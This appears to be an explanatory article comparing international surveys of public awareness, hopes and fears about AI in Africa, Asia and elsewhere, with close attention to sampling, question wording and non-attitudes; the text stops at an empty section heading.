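# Public views of AI risk and trust outside the West

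## What do surveys on AI ask, and whom do they reach?

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) covers what ordinary people know about the technology, what good or harm they expect from it and whom they trust to control it. Governments and international bodies are writing rules, such as testing requirements, licences and duties to report incidents, to prevent serious harm from AI. This work is usually called AI safety governance. Most of the people whom the technology will affect live in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. "Non-Western publics" is a loose label for them because it covers people with as little in common as a maize farmer in Kenya and an engineer in Seoul.

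Comparable evidence on what people outside the West think comes mainly from four survey programmes. The World Risk Poll, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and the Ipsos AI Monitor have asked about AI directly. Afrobarometer apparently has not, but it is the main source on how Africans regard their public institutions, including those that would have to regulate AI. The programmes reach different groups of people and ask different questions, which explains a good part of the apparent contradiction between their headline numbers.

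### Four survey programmes

The World Risk Poll has a much wider reach than the other programmes. It belongs to Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity in London, and the American polling company Gallup conducts it every two years as a ten-minute block of questions in the Gallup World Poll. According to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), Gallup interviewed 154,195 people in 2019, 125,911 in 2021 and 143,459 in 2025, all aged 15 or over. In 2025 it interviewed people face to face in 93 countries and territories and by telephone in 46, while respondents in China filled in a web form.

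The Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan American institute funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its report *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and used separate samples for the United States. Interviewers visited people in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and telephoned people in thirteen others, most of them richer. The survey's only South Asian data come from India.

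The market research company Ipsos has published its AI Monitor survey every year since 2022. The 2025 edition covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The list of countries changes from year to year. In 2026 it had 32, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). Ipsos interviews people mainly online. Its customers are companies, which helps to explain why Ipsos asks about products and services.

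Three professors founded Afrobarometer in 1999, when African leaders often claimed to speak for citizens whom nobody had polled. It is now a non-profit company headquartered in Accra. *AB@25* describes how its national partners interview 1,200 to 2,400 people per country, face to face, in the language the respondent prefers. Aid agencies, the World Bank, the European Union and private foundations fund Afrobarometer. Its tenth round of surveys covered 38 countries in 2024 and 2025, and Afrobarometer (2026) announced in July 2026 that fieldwork for Round 11 had begun in Zimbabwe and Gabon.

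| | World Risk Poll | Pew Global Attitudes Survey | Ipsos AI Monitor | Afrobarometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Lloyd's Register Foundation | Pew Research Center | Ipsos | Aid agencies, foundations, international bodies |
| Reach | Over 120 countries per wave | 25 countries (2025) | 30 countries (2025), 32 (2026) | 38 African countries (2024–25) |
| Interview method | Mostly face to face, otherwise telephone; web in China in 2023 and 2025 | Face to face or telephone; probability panels in Australia and the US | Mainly online | Face to face |
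| AI attitude question | Will AI "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in this country? | How does more AI in daily life make you feel? | Do products and services using AI make you excited? Nervous? | None found |
| Middle or double answer | "Neither" | "Equally concerned and excited" | Can report both feelings | – |
| Years asked | 2019, 2021 | 2025 | Yearly since 2022 | – |

### Who gets an interview

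In a probability sample, nearly every adult has a known chance of selection, so the results apply to the whole country within a calculable margin of error. In a typical country where it interviews people face to face, Gallup draws 100 to 125 small areas at random. Where it has population figures, it gives more populous areas a higher chance of selection. The interviewer goes to a fixed starting address, turns right and tries every third household. A computer then picks one member of the household. People can't volunteer, and they don't need a phone or an internet connection to be selected. Afrobarometer uses a similar method. For its *Kenya Round 10 summary of results* (2024), its Kenyan partner interviewed a random sample of 2,400 adult citizens, with a stated margin of error of two percentage points.

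That margin comes from a standard formula, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of interviews. With p at one half, 2,400 interviews give a margin of 2.0 points and 1,000 give 3.1. The formula assumes that the researchers drew each person separately, but interviewers do eight or ten interviews in one neighbourhood. Neighbours resemble each other, so each extra interview there adds less information. Researchers correct for this with a "design effect", which for clustering equals 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ is the similarity of answers within it. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's worked example, ten interviews per cluster and a similarity of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so 3.1 points becomes about 4.3. Afrobarometer's two points for Kenya match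 the simple formula, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider. A gap of five points between two countries with 1,000 interviews each could easily be due to chance.

People in poorer countries are more willing to take part in polls. The median response rate for the 2025 World Risk Poll was 70% in Central and Western Africa and 65% in Southern Asia, against 3% in Northern and Western Europe, where Gallup interviews people by telephone. A low response rate leaves more room for error if the people who refuse differ from those who answer, though it does not by itself make a sample wrong.

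Most commercial polls draw on online panels, which are pools of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. For the World Risk Poll in China in 2023 and 2025, Gallup bought access to commercial panels and filled quotas by age, gender, region and education. It then weighted the answers to resemble the population, but it warns that conventional margins of error do not apply. The problem is self-selection rather than answering online. Pew's American panel also answers mostly online, but it counts as a probability sample because Pew recruits its members from randomly drawn home addresses.

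Coverage error arises when a survey cannot reach part of the population. For Afrobarometer's *Africans increasingly online but digital safety remains low* (2026), interviewers telephoned adults in seven countries who had a mobile phone and said they went online. This design suits a study of internet users, but the answers would be misleading if taken to represent all adults. Joseph Asunka, Afrobarometer's chief executive, and Dianna English report in *Connected and Concerned* that 84% of adults with internet connectivity go online daily or a few times a week. The share among all adults must be lower, since this figure excludes people without a connection.

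Weighting does not fix this. A pollster can give more weight to the few rural women on a panel, but those women all have internet access. The missing group in Africa is large. Drawing on surveys in 39 countries, Afrobarometer concluded in *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) that a lack of devices, electricity, connections and skills still shuts most Africans out of the digital economy. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly tend to be keener on AI, so leaving out people who are offline probably biases the results.

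### What respondents hear, and what they can answer

The polls do not all ask about the same thing. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) contains the full questionnaires. In 2019, respondents were given a short list and said whether each item would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in their country over the next 20 years. AI was the third item, after genetically modified food and nuclear power, and was described as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", "often known as artificial intelligence". In 2021, AI had its own question, which described the machines as making decisions "on their own" and came right after a question about whether the respondent would feel safe in a car without a driver. These changes are small, but the newer version may lead respondents to picture a more independent and more physical machine, and a shift of a few points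 between 2019 and 2021 could come from the wording alone.

Pew described AI in tamer terms. Its interviewers first told people that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much they had heard about it. They then asked how the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. Pew also asked about their trust in the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos asks about "products and services using AI", which suggests an app or a shop assistant more than a thinking robot.

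No wording would suit every respondent. Survey experts advising the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommended keeping overly technical terms out of questionnaires because such terms may confuse or mislead people in multilingual or low-literacy settings. Gallup went further in 2021 and offered no explanation of its question. If a respondent asked what it meant, the interviewer was to reply, "Please think about how you understand this issue," and add that people without an opinion should just say so.

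The answer options matter at least as much. A shopkeeper in Nairobi might like the translation app on her phone but worry that AI will take her son's job. Gallup would press her to choose between help and harm, unless she insisted on "neither". Pew would let her say "equally concerned and excited". Ipsos would count her among both the excited and the nervous. The same views would therefore produce three accurate but quite different headlines. Gallup also asked about the country over 20 years, while Pew and Ipsos ask about the respondent's own feelings.

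Survey researchers call an answer a "non-attitude" when someone with no prior opinion makes it up on the spot. Giving people an explicit option not to state an opinion reduces the number of non-attitudes and raises the no-answer rate, which is the share who do not know, have no opinion or refuse. The World Risk Poll listed "don't have an opinion" as a separate answer from "don't know". Pew offered "not sure" on its trust question, but its question on feelings offered only three substantive answers, and interviewers recorded "don't know" and refusals together.

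When Pew asked how AI made them feel, 26% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians gave no answer, against 1% of Americans. In India, 16% of all adults were more excited than concerned, but the share is about 22% among those who answered, so a comparison with the United States depends on which figure is used. Some people who chose Pew's middle answer may also have had no view and picked it to be polite. The published percentages cannot separate them from people with mixed feelings.

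Ipsos's format has a different weakness. Much of its questionnaire consists of statements, and it reports the share who agree, which leaves it open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one is given out of courtesy, haste or deference. In Ipsos (2026), for example, 49% agreed that AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its environmental costs. Ipsos's *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average across 30 countries in 2025, 52% said that AI products excited them and 53% that they made them nervous. The two add up to 105%, so at least 5% must have reported both feelings, and the real overlap may be much larger.

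In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), Ipsos interprets the overlap between excitement and nervousness about AI as real ambivalence, with the same people often feeling both. This is reasonable, since many thoughtful people do feel both. But a respondent who agrees with everything would give the same answers, and this pair of questions cannot distinguish ambivalence from a habit of agreeing. Pew and Gallup make respondents choose between opposed answers, which leaves less room for that habit.

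In some countries, pollsters cannot ask every question they want to. Gallup did not ask people in Bahrain, Kuwait, Morocco, Niger, Oman, Saudi Arabia or Tajikistan the World Risk Poll's question on whether the government cares about people's wellbeing. Data on institutional trust, meaning confidence that a government, court or regulator will do its job properly, are therefore missing for some of the places where people might be most careful about giving an opinion. Afrobarometer records who each respondent believed had sponsored the interview, so analysts can at least check whether people who suspected the government had sent the interviewer gave more favourable answers.

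### The gaps in the record

The World Risk Poll included its AI question only in 2019 and 2021. The 2023 and 2025 questionnaires have no question about AI. A note beside the 2019 item lists 2023 among the years that repeated it, but the 2023 questionnaire in the same document does not include it. The closest question in 2025 is an open one about the greatest risk to the respondent's safety in daily life. Interviewers could record an answer under "Internet/technology related risks", a category that would combine fear of AI with fear of online fraud.

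The only near-global measure of whether people expect AI to help or harm their country predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and through which much of the world first encountered the technology. Most respondents had never knowingly used a thinking machine and were reacting to the idea of one. The measure remains useful for comparing countries in those years, but it is a weak guide to opinion in 2026. The series could resume, since Lloyd's Register Foundation invites outside proposals for future questions.

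Afrobarometer has a wider gap in its coverage of AI. None of the 359 variables from its Round 10 survey in Mauritius concerns AI, according to the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry, *Afrobarometer Survey 2024* (2025). The variables cover trust in 13 kinds of institution and leader, from the president and the courts to the health ministry and religious leaders, as well as the influence of the former colonial power, compulsory childhood vaccination and how often people use the internet. National questionnaires vary (the Mauritian one has its own items on cyclones and drugs), so this list cannot rule out an AI question in another of the 38 countries, but it is good evidence about the questions they share. When Round 10 began, Afrobarometer (2024) named reproductive health, the cost of living and migration among its special topics.

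A search of Afrobarometer's published results up to mid-2026 found nothing on attitudes to AI either. Its 2024 telephone surveys dealt with digital use and cybersecurity. Asunka and English's review of its digital findings since 2024 covers internet access, online security and privacy, but not attitudes to AI.

It is unclear whether Afrobarometer's Round 11 will change this. The new themes announced in July 2026 are democratic resilience, Africa in international politics, financial inclusion and political populism, and do not include AI. In June 2026 the newest questionnaires in Afrobarometer's online catalogue were still those of Round 10. Round 11 could still ask about AI, because Afrobarometer has decided to put more special-topic questions into odd-numbered rounds. Of these four programmes, only Pew has asked a probability sample of Africans about AI since ChatGPT appeared, and it did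 so in three countries.

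## How many people in Africa and South Asia have heard of AI?

The three African countries in Pew's 25-country survey were Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Pew asked people whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about AI. Almost half of Kenyans said they had heard nothing, as did about a third of adults in Nigeria, South Africa and India. Kenya and India were the only two of the 25 countries where fewer than half of adults said they had heard even a little.

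| % of adults, early 2025 | A lot | A little | Nothing at all | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 12 | 36 | 49 | 4 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 44 | 32 | 6 |
| South Africa | 30 | 31 | 34 | 6 |
| India | 14 | 32 | 35 | 19 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 36 | 43 | 3 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 5 | 0 |

These figures come from Poushter and colleagues, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. Nineteen percent of Indian respondents gave no answer, the highest share in the survey (Turkey came next with 7%). Someone who has never heard a term may well say "I don't know" rather than "nothing at all", so the true share of Indians who had not heard of AI is between 35% and 54%, and probably well above 35%.

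Awareness of AI is closely linked to national income. Across the 25 countries in Pew's analysis, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI had a correlation of 0.81 with GDP per capita, so income statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between countries. South Korea is an exception, since only 21% of its adults had heard a lot. South Africa is another, since 30% had, the same share as in Spain. But 34% of South Africans had heard nothing about AI, compared with 14% of Spaniards.

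Young adults had heard more about AI than older adults in almost every country surveyed, though the gap is narrow where few people have heard much. In Kenya, 14% of adults under 35 had heard a lot, compared with 7% of those aged 50 and over. The shares were 20% and 9% in Nigeria and 19% and 9% in India, while in South Africa Pew found no statistically significant difference. Among Americans aged 50 and over, 38% had heard a lot, well above the share of young Kenyans.

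In about half of the 25 countries, men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI. In Hungary, 49% of men had, compared with 27% of women. In all 25 countries, people who used the internet more often were more likely to have heard a lot. In Poland, 68% of people who were online almost constantly had, compared with 26% of those online less often. Age, schooling and internet use are correlated, and Pew's simple comparisons cannot separate their effects.

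### A second survey in South Africa

A second national survey, the South African Social Attitudes Survey, provides a check on Pew's result for South Africa. The Human Sciences Research Council, a public research body, has run it every year since 2003. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank, designed AI questions for the 2024/25 round, and *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings. Fieldworkers interviewed 3,095 people aged 16 and over, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

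*One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (The Conversation, 2025), by two of the researchers, reports that 37% of respondents had never heard of AI and that another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. Pew's figure for "nothing at all" was 34%, with 6% giving no answer. The two organisations used separate samples and different questions, but their figures are within three points, about as close as surveys of this size can be expected to come. The interviewers used whichever official language the respondent preferred, so poor English is unlikely to explain the result.

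Most of what people did know about AI came from social media. Only 4% had learnt about it through formal education and 2% at work. Nearly 47% thought its effect on society was largely positive, and 40% had no clear leaning. A similar share had never heard of AI, and many of them may be the same people. The Global Center on AI Governance hopes to repeat the study in other African countries, which would be valuable because the awareness figures for Kenya and Nigeria come only from Pew.

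### Internet access and online safety in Africa

If people mainly hear about AI on social media, those who are offline are unlikely to hear about it. *Africa's digital divide is closing* (van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke, 2025) draws on 53,444 Afrobarometer interviews conducted in 39 countries between late 2021 and mid-2023. On average, 46% of adults never used the internet and 31% used it every day. Although 82% owned a mobile phone, only 47% had a smartphone. Smartphone ownership was 64% in urban areas and 32% in rural ones, and 85% among people with post-secondary education compared with 17% among those with no formal schooling.

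These are averages of countries, so Seychelles counts as much as Nigeria, and access varies widely between them. In Mauritius, 81% of adults went online at least a few times a week, compared with about one in ten in Madagascar. Across 34 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in both 2016–18 and 2021–23, the share going online that often rose from 32% to 45%, and it is probably higher now.

Many people who do go online worry about their security there. Afrobarometer's telephone survey of internet users, which Asunka and English date to late 2024, covered Angola, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania. Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) reports that 52% of respondents were concerned about the security of their personal information, and 81% thought mobile phones were more vulnerable to online harm than computers and other devices. Only 32% felt somewhat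 or very familiar with ways to protect themselves. Most (72%) used strong passwords, but only 33% used two-factor authentication, which adds a second check such as a code sent to the phone. They learnt about online safety mainly from friends and family (62%) and social media (60%).

These findings suggest that people can care about some of the harms that AI rules cover, such as the misuse of personal data, while knowing little about AI itself. They don't measure views of AI, but in the South African survey, respondents who talked about AI named scams among their worries.

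### Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal

There are fewer data on awareness of AI in the rest of South Asia, though that is changing. Between February and May 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed people in 36 countries, including Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, as well as Ghana. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported that awareness of AI is growing, based on what appears to be the same survey with the United States added. The 2025 percentages above are therefore probably somewhat low by now.

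The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had surveyed people in Bangladesh and Pakistan earlier, by telephone. Its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* covered about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa, between November 2024 and January 2025. In some countries interviewers dialled random numbers and filled quotas by age, gender and education. This is a reasonable way to study attitudes but a poor way to count people who have never heard of AI, because people without a phone are among the most likely not to have heard of it.

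Pollsters in the region have more often measured use of AI than awareness of it. In April 2026, CW Pakistan's *Only 15 Percent Of Pakistanis Have Used AI Tools* (2026) reported a Gallup Pakistan survey on the use of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The share of users was 8% among less educated people and 52% among the highly educated, according to Chitral Today's *Around 85% Pakistanis Unfamiliar With AI Tools, Survey Reveals* (2026). That headline seems to count everyone who has not used AI as unfamiliar with it, but people can hear of AI without using it. In the United States, 95% of people have heard of AI, although Microsoft estimates that only 31% use it.

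Surveys of city dwellers, by contrast, overstate how many people have heard of AI. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports that the research firm Forrester found 95% of people in metropolitan India knew about AI, compared with 65% of Australians. In Pew's national samples, 46% of Indians and 97% of Australians had heard at least a little about it. Much of the gap between the two Indian figures must come from Forrester leaving out villages and small towns. Forrester presumably also asked a more demanding question, since its Australian figure is so far below Pew's.

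For Nepal there is apparently no national awareness figure, only an estimate of use.

### How many people use chatbots?

That estimate comes from Microsoft, which publishes figures for the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images and includes chatbots. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age population used it in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reported that the share was 27.5% in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones. The gap had grown by 1.5 points.

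AI use differs a good deal between South Asian countries. Microsoft estimated it for late 2025 at 15.7% in India, close to the world average, but at 7.1% in Bangladesh and 6.6% in Sri Lanka, according to Samarawickrama in *Sri Lanka sees slow growth in AI use*. Earlier estimates in the Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka’s AI adoption trails globe and region despite hub ambitions* put it at 12.3% in Nepal and 9.7% in Pakistan.

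Microsoft (2026) estimates AI use from anonymised data that its own products send back, not from a survey. It then adjusts the data for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The estimates depend more on these adjustments where people go online by phone, as they mostly do in Africa. Only 18% of adults in the 39-country Afrobarometer study owned a computer, so estimates for such places are probably rougher than those for Europe. The gap between Microsoft's 9.7% for Pakistan and Gallup Pakistan's 15% is not surprising, because Gallup Pakistan asked later and counted people who had ever used an AI tool, while Microsoft counts use within a set period.

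### What people call AI, and what they picture

Pew's published questionnaire is in English, but many people in Kenya, Nigeria and India would hear the question in another language. The usual term in Hindi and Bengali is *kritrim buddhimatta* and in Urdu *masnui zahanat*, both literal translations of "artificial intelligence". A Hausa speaker may hear *ƙirƙirarriyar basira*, roughly "invented insight". Swahili has several competing terms, including *akili mnemba* and *akili bandia*. *Bandia* also means fake, so the phrase may sound more suspect than the English.

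Most of these terms are formal coinages. A student in Lucknow who uses ChatGPT every evening and calls it "AI" or just "ChatGPT" could truthfully tell an interviewer that she has never heard of *kritrim buddhimatta*. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing the local term with the English one, so we don't know how often this happens.

Before adding AI questions to its 2026 World Poll, Gallup asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to talk through draft versions. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) reports that when asked what AI meant to them, participants generally described chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT".

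Gallup also tested an abstract definition, that AI lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but it confused people more than it helped them. Gallup replaced it with a list of common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country. Pew's 2025 definition was also abstract, and its examples, recognising speech or pictures, were not what Gallup's participants had in mind. Pew may therefore have counted some people who know about chatbots as having heard nothing of AI. Gallup's 48 interviews in four countries are far too few to estimate how many.

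### Feelings about something people had not heard of

Low awareness complicates every later question in a poll. Pew apparently asked everyone how they felt about AI, since its published questionnaire has no instruction to skip respondents who had heard nothing about it. Poushter and colleagues also note that in a few countries people who were less aware of AI were less likely to answer, which Pew could only have observed by asking them.

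This makes it possible to calculate the minimum share of people who described a feeling about something they said they had not heard of. In Kenya, 49% of adults had heard nothing about AI, and 10% gave no answer about their feelings. (Subtracting the three published answers from 100 gives 9% because of rounding.) Even if everyone who gave no answer had heard nothing about AI, that leaves 39% of Kenyan adults who had heard nothing and still said how it made them feel. That is about four in five of those who had heard nothing. If some of the people who gave no answer had heard of AI, the share is higher, up to 49% of all adults.

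The same subtraction gives 35 − 26 = 9% for India, but this leaves out the 19% of Indians who did not answer the awareness question. Counting them as not having heard of AI raises the minimum to 54 − 26 = 28%.

| % of all adults | Had heard nothing | No answer on feelings | Minimum who had heard nothing but gave a feeling | Minimum if no answer on awareness counts as "nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
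| Kenya | 49 | 10 | 39 | 43 |
| South Africa | 34 | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Nigeria | 32 | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| India | 35 | 26 | 9 | 28 |
| United States | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Rounding could move any of these minimums by about a point. In India, the minimum is 9%, but the true share who answered on the spot could be as high as 35%, even without counting those who skipped the awareness question.

It is harder to say how many of these answers were non-attitudes. The interviewer had just read out Pew's definition, and a Kenyan typist might have had firm opinions about machines that do human work long before she heard the term "AI". Others may have known chatbots by a different name. But the calculation leaves out everyone who had heard "a little", and some of them were surely making up answers on the spot too. At the least, a large part of what Pew recorded as Kenyan opinion on AI was first reactions to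 a one-sentence description.

Gallup takes a different approach in its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. It first asks whether people have heard of AI, and skips the questions on use and attitudes for those who have not. Lau and Nugroho found that people who knew of AI but did not use it could often give reasoned answers. One Indian non-user, for example, explained that AI tools improve with more training data. Excluding people who have not heard of AI removes the most obvious non-attitudes, but the results then no longer describe all adults. In a country like Kenya, they would cover perhaps half of adults, who are likely to be younger, better educated and more often online than the rest. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, in what appear to be early results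 from this poll. If so, comparing them with Pew's results means comparing people who have heard of AI with all adults.

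## What do nationally representative polls find about hopes and fears?

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), the most recent edition to ask people what they expected from AI, surveyed 121 countries and territories in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Worldwide, 39% of respondents expected AI to mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, 28% expected it to mostly harm them, and 30% had no opinion or didn't know. Men were more likely than women to expect AI to mostly help (42% against 35%), but the shares expecting harm differed by only two points.

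Eastern Africa was by far the most pessimistic region and the only one where a majority (51%) expected AI to do harm. Only 22% expected it to help. In Tanzania, 62% expected harm, as did 57% in both Kenya and Uganda, and no more than a quarter of people in any of the three expected help. Pessimists also outnumbered optimists in the rest of Africa, but by less. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected help and 13% harm. South Koreans (70% to 15%) and Japanese (62% to 13%) were more hopeful than Chinese respondents (56% to 13%).

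In Southern Asia, 36% of people expected AI to cause harm and 31% expected it to help. Larger countries count for more in these regional averages, so the result mostly reflects opinion in India. The foundation's chapter on AI gives no separate help-and-harm figures for India, Pakistan, Bangladesh or their neighbours, though anyone can download the data. It does give a few national results on driverless cars. In Afghanistan, 44% of people said they would feel safe in one, as did 38% in Nepal, compared with 27% worldwide. Both countries were in the top ten. Afghan men (54%) were much more likely than Afghan women (34%) to say they would feel safe.

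### Africa and Europe swapped places

Africa as a whole had looked hopeful two years before the East African result. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020), a University of Oxford analysis of the 2019 wave, found that 41% of Africans expected AI to mostly help and 31% expected it to mostly harm. The table compares the paper's regional averages with those of 2021. The foundation split Africa into four regions and Europe into three in 2021, so the table gives the lowest and highest regional figures for each continent that year.

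| % of respondents | Help, 2019 | Harm, 2019 | Help, 2021 | Harm, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59 | 11 | 57 | 13 |
| Southeast Asia | 37 | 25 | 33 | 27 |
| South Asia | 31 | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle East | 38 | 33 | 32 | 32 |
| Africa | 41 | 31 | 22–30 | 33–51 |
| Europe | 38 | 43 | 38–48 | 27–35 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 | 49 | 30 | 34 |
| North America | 41 | 47 | 33 | 34 |

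Between 2019 and 2021, the balance of opinion about AI shifted from hope to fear in Africa and from fear to hope in Europe. The hopeful share in Africa apparently fell by at least 11 points, since it was no higher than 30% in any African region in 2021. World totals barely changed because opinion hardly moved in the huge populations of East and South Asia. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) found that 41% of people worldwide expected AI to help and 30% expected it to harm, close to the 2021 result.

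Sampling error cannot explain shifts this large across a continent, where Gallup interviewed tens of thousands of people. The 2021 poll covered 21 fewer countries, which may account for some of the change, but the new question wording probably accounts for more. In North America, the share of people who chose neither help nor harm rose from 12% in 2019 to about a third in 2021, which looks more like an effect of the questionnaire than a real change in opinion. The preceding question in 2021, on driverless cars, may also have made people think of dangerous machines, since in every country more people said they would feel unsafe in one than safe. But that would not obviously make Africans more fearful and Europeans less so. Covid-19 also arrived between the two polls.

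Nobody seems to have separated these causes. The 51% for Eastern Africa is a sound measure of how people answered one question in 2021, but weak evidence of lasting African pessimism about AI.

Neudert and colleagues also overstate how hopeful South Asians are about AI. They conclude that people in South and East Asia were much more likely to see AI as beneficial, but their own figures support this only for East Asia and show South Asians almost evenly split.

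### Concern and excitement in 2025

Pew's 2025 survey asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about AI in daily life. Poushter and colleagues report that in the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally both. The excited group was larger than the concerned group in only two countries, Israel and South Korea.

| % of adults, early 2025 | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | More concerned, among those who answered |
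|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 51 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 51 |
| Argentina | 39 | 41 | 13 | 6 | 41 |
| Mexico | 35 | 47 | 13 | 6 | 37 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 | 34 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 10 | 34 |
| South Africa | 30 | 42 | 18 | 10 | 33 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 28 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 16 |

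The last column shows the share who were more concerned as a percentage of those who gave any answer. For India, that is 19 out of 74, or about 26%. Concern in India still looks low, but the gap with the United States shrinks from 31 points to 25, and Nigeria rises to within a few points of Kenya and South Africa.

This calculation assumes that people who gave no answer would have split like those who did. They may not have, since in a few countries they tended to have heard less about AI. The concerned share in India would be 45% if everyone who gave no answer was concerned, and 19% if none of them was. The assumption barely affects the South Korean figure, because almost everyone there answered.

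### Did Kenyans become less afraid?

In 2021, 57% of Kenyans expected AI to mostly harm their country. In 2025, 31% were more concerned than excited about AI. These are answers to different questions, so they are not evidence that fear nearly halved once people had seen what chatbots could do.

The two polls' results for Kenya differ mainly because of the middle answer. Only 2% of people worldwide answered "neither" in 2021, while 43% of Kenyans told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. This difference could arise even if no Kenyans changed their minds between the polls, because people can feel excited about a technology that they expect to do more harm than good. Of the 57% of Kenyans who expected harm in 2021, 31 points could have become Pew's "mainly concerned" group, and the other 26 could have joined the 43% in the middle.

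Leaving out people who took neither side gives a fairer comparison. In 2021, at most 25% of Kenyans expected AI to help, so about 70% or more of those who took a side were negative. In 2025, 31% were mainly concerned and 17% mainly excited, so about 65% of those who took a side were negative. This removes most of the apparent fall in negative views, and sampling error or the other differences between the two questions could easily explain the rest. Kenyans may still have become less or more afraid, but no pollster had asked them the same question in both years.

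In Pew Research Center's repeated polls of Americans, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

### The polls of 2026

Pew repeated its question abroad in 2026, in 37 countries. Lippert describes both concern and excitement about AI, and pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news summary, lists some of the national results. Concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States (52%), Brazil (52%) and Canada (50%). Excitement outweighed concern in five countries: Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

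The share of Nigerians who were mainly excited rose from 20% to 25%, a small change for surveys of this kind but enough for the excited to outnumber the concerned. In Ghana, the excited share was 27%. These two West African countries were therefore among the most positive in the survey, which is further evidence against a single African view.

Only 10% of Bangladeshis were mainly excited, and even fewer were mainly concerned. The rest, about 80% or more, either felt both equally or gave no answer. Bangladesh is probably undecided rather than hopeful, but a ranking based on whether excitement exceeds concern would count it as hopeful.

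People were gloomier about jobs and inequality. In every country except Nigeria, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer. In all 37 countries, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Even in Pakistan, the most hopeful country on this question, only 24% expected the gap to narrow.

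South Korea ranked highest on both job losses (76%, tied with Australia) and inequality (54%), yet was one of the few countries where excitement outweighed concern. Koreans apparently see large risks but like the technology anyway. Low concern on Pew's question about feelings is therefore weak evidence that people see little risk, and the same caution should apply to India and Nigeria.

Gallup's new World Poll questions produced much more positive results in the same month. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of 37 countries. The results probably differ from Pew's because the questions were different. Gallup first tested a question asking whether AI's future made people more hopeful or more worried, but many test participants in four countries objected to the choice. Lau and Nugroho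 quote an Indian participant who was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African business owner called ChatGPT his 15th employee, but he also worried about jobs in his country and thought that AI might kill people.

Gallup asked separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry, so South African respondents could report several, while Pew allowed only one answer. Gallup's results also leave out people who had never heard of AI.

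### Which people are hopeful

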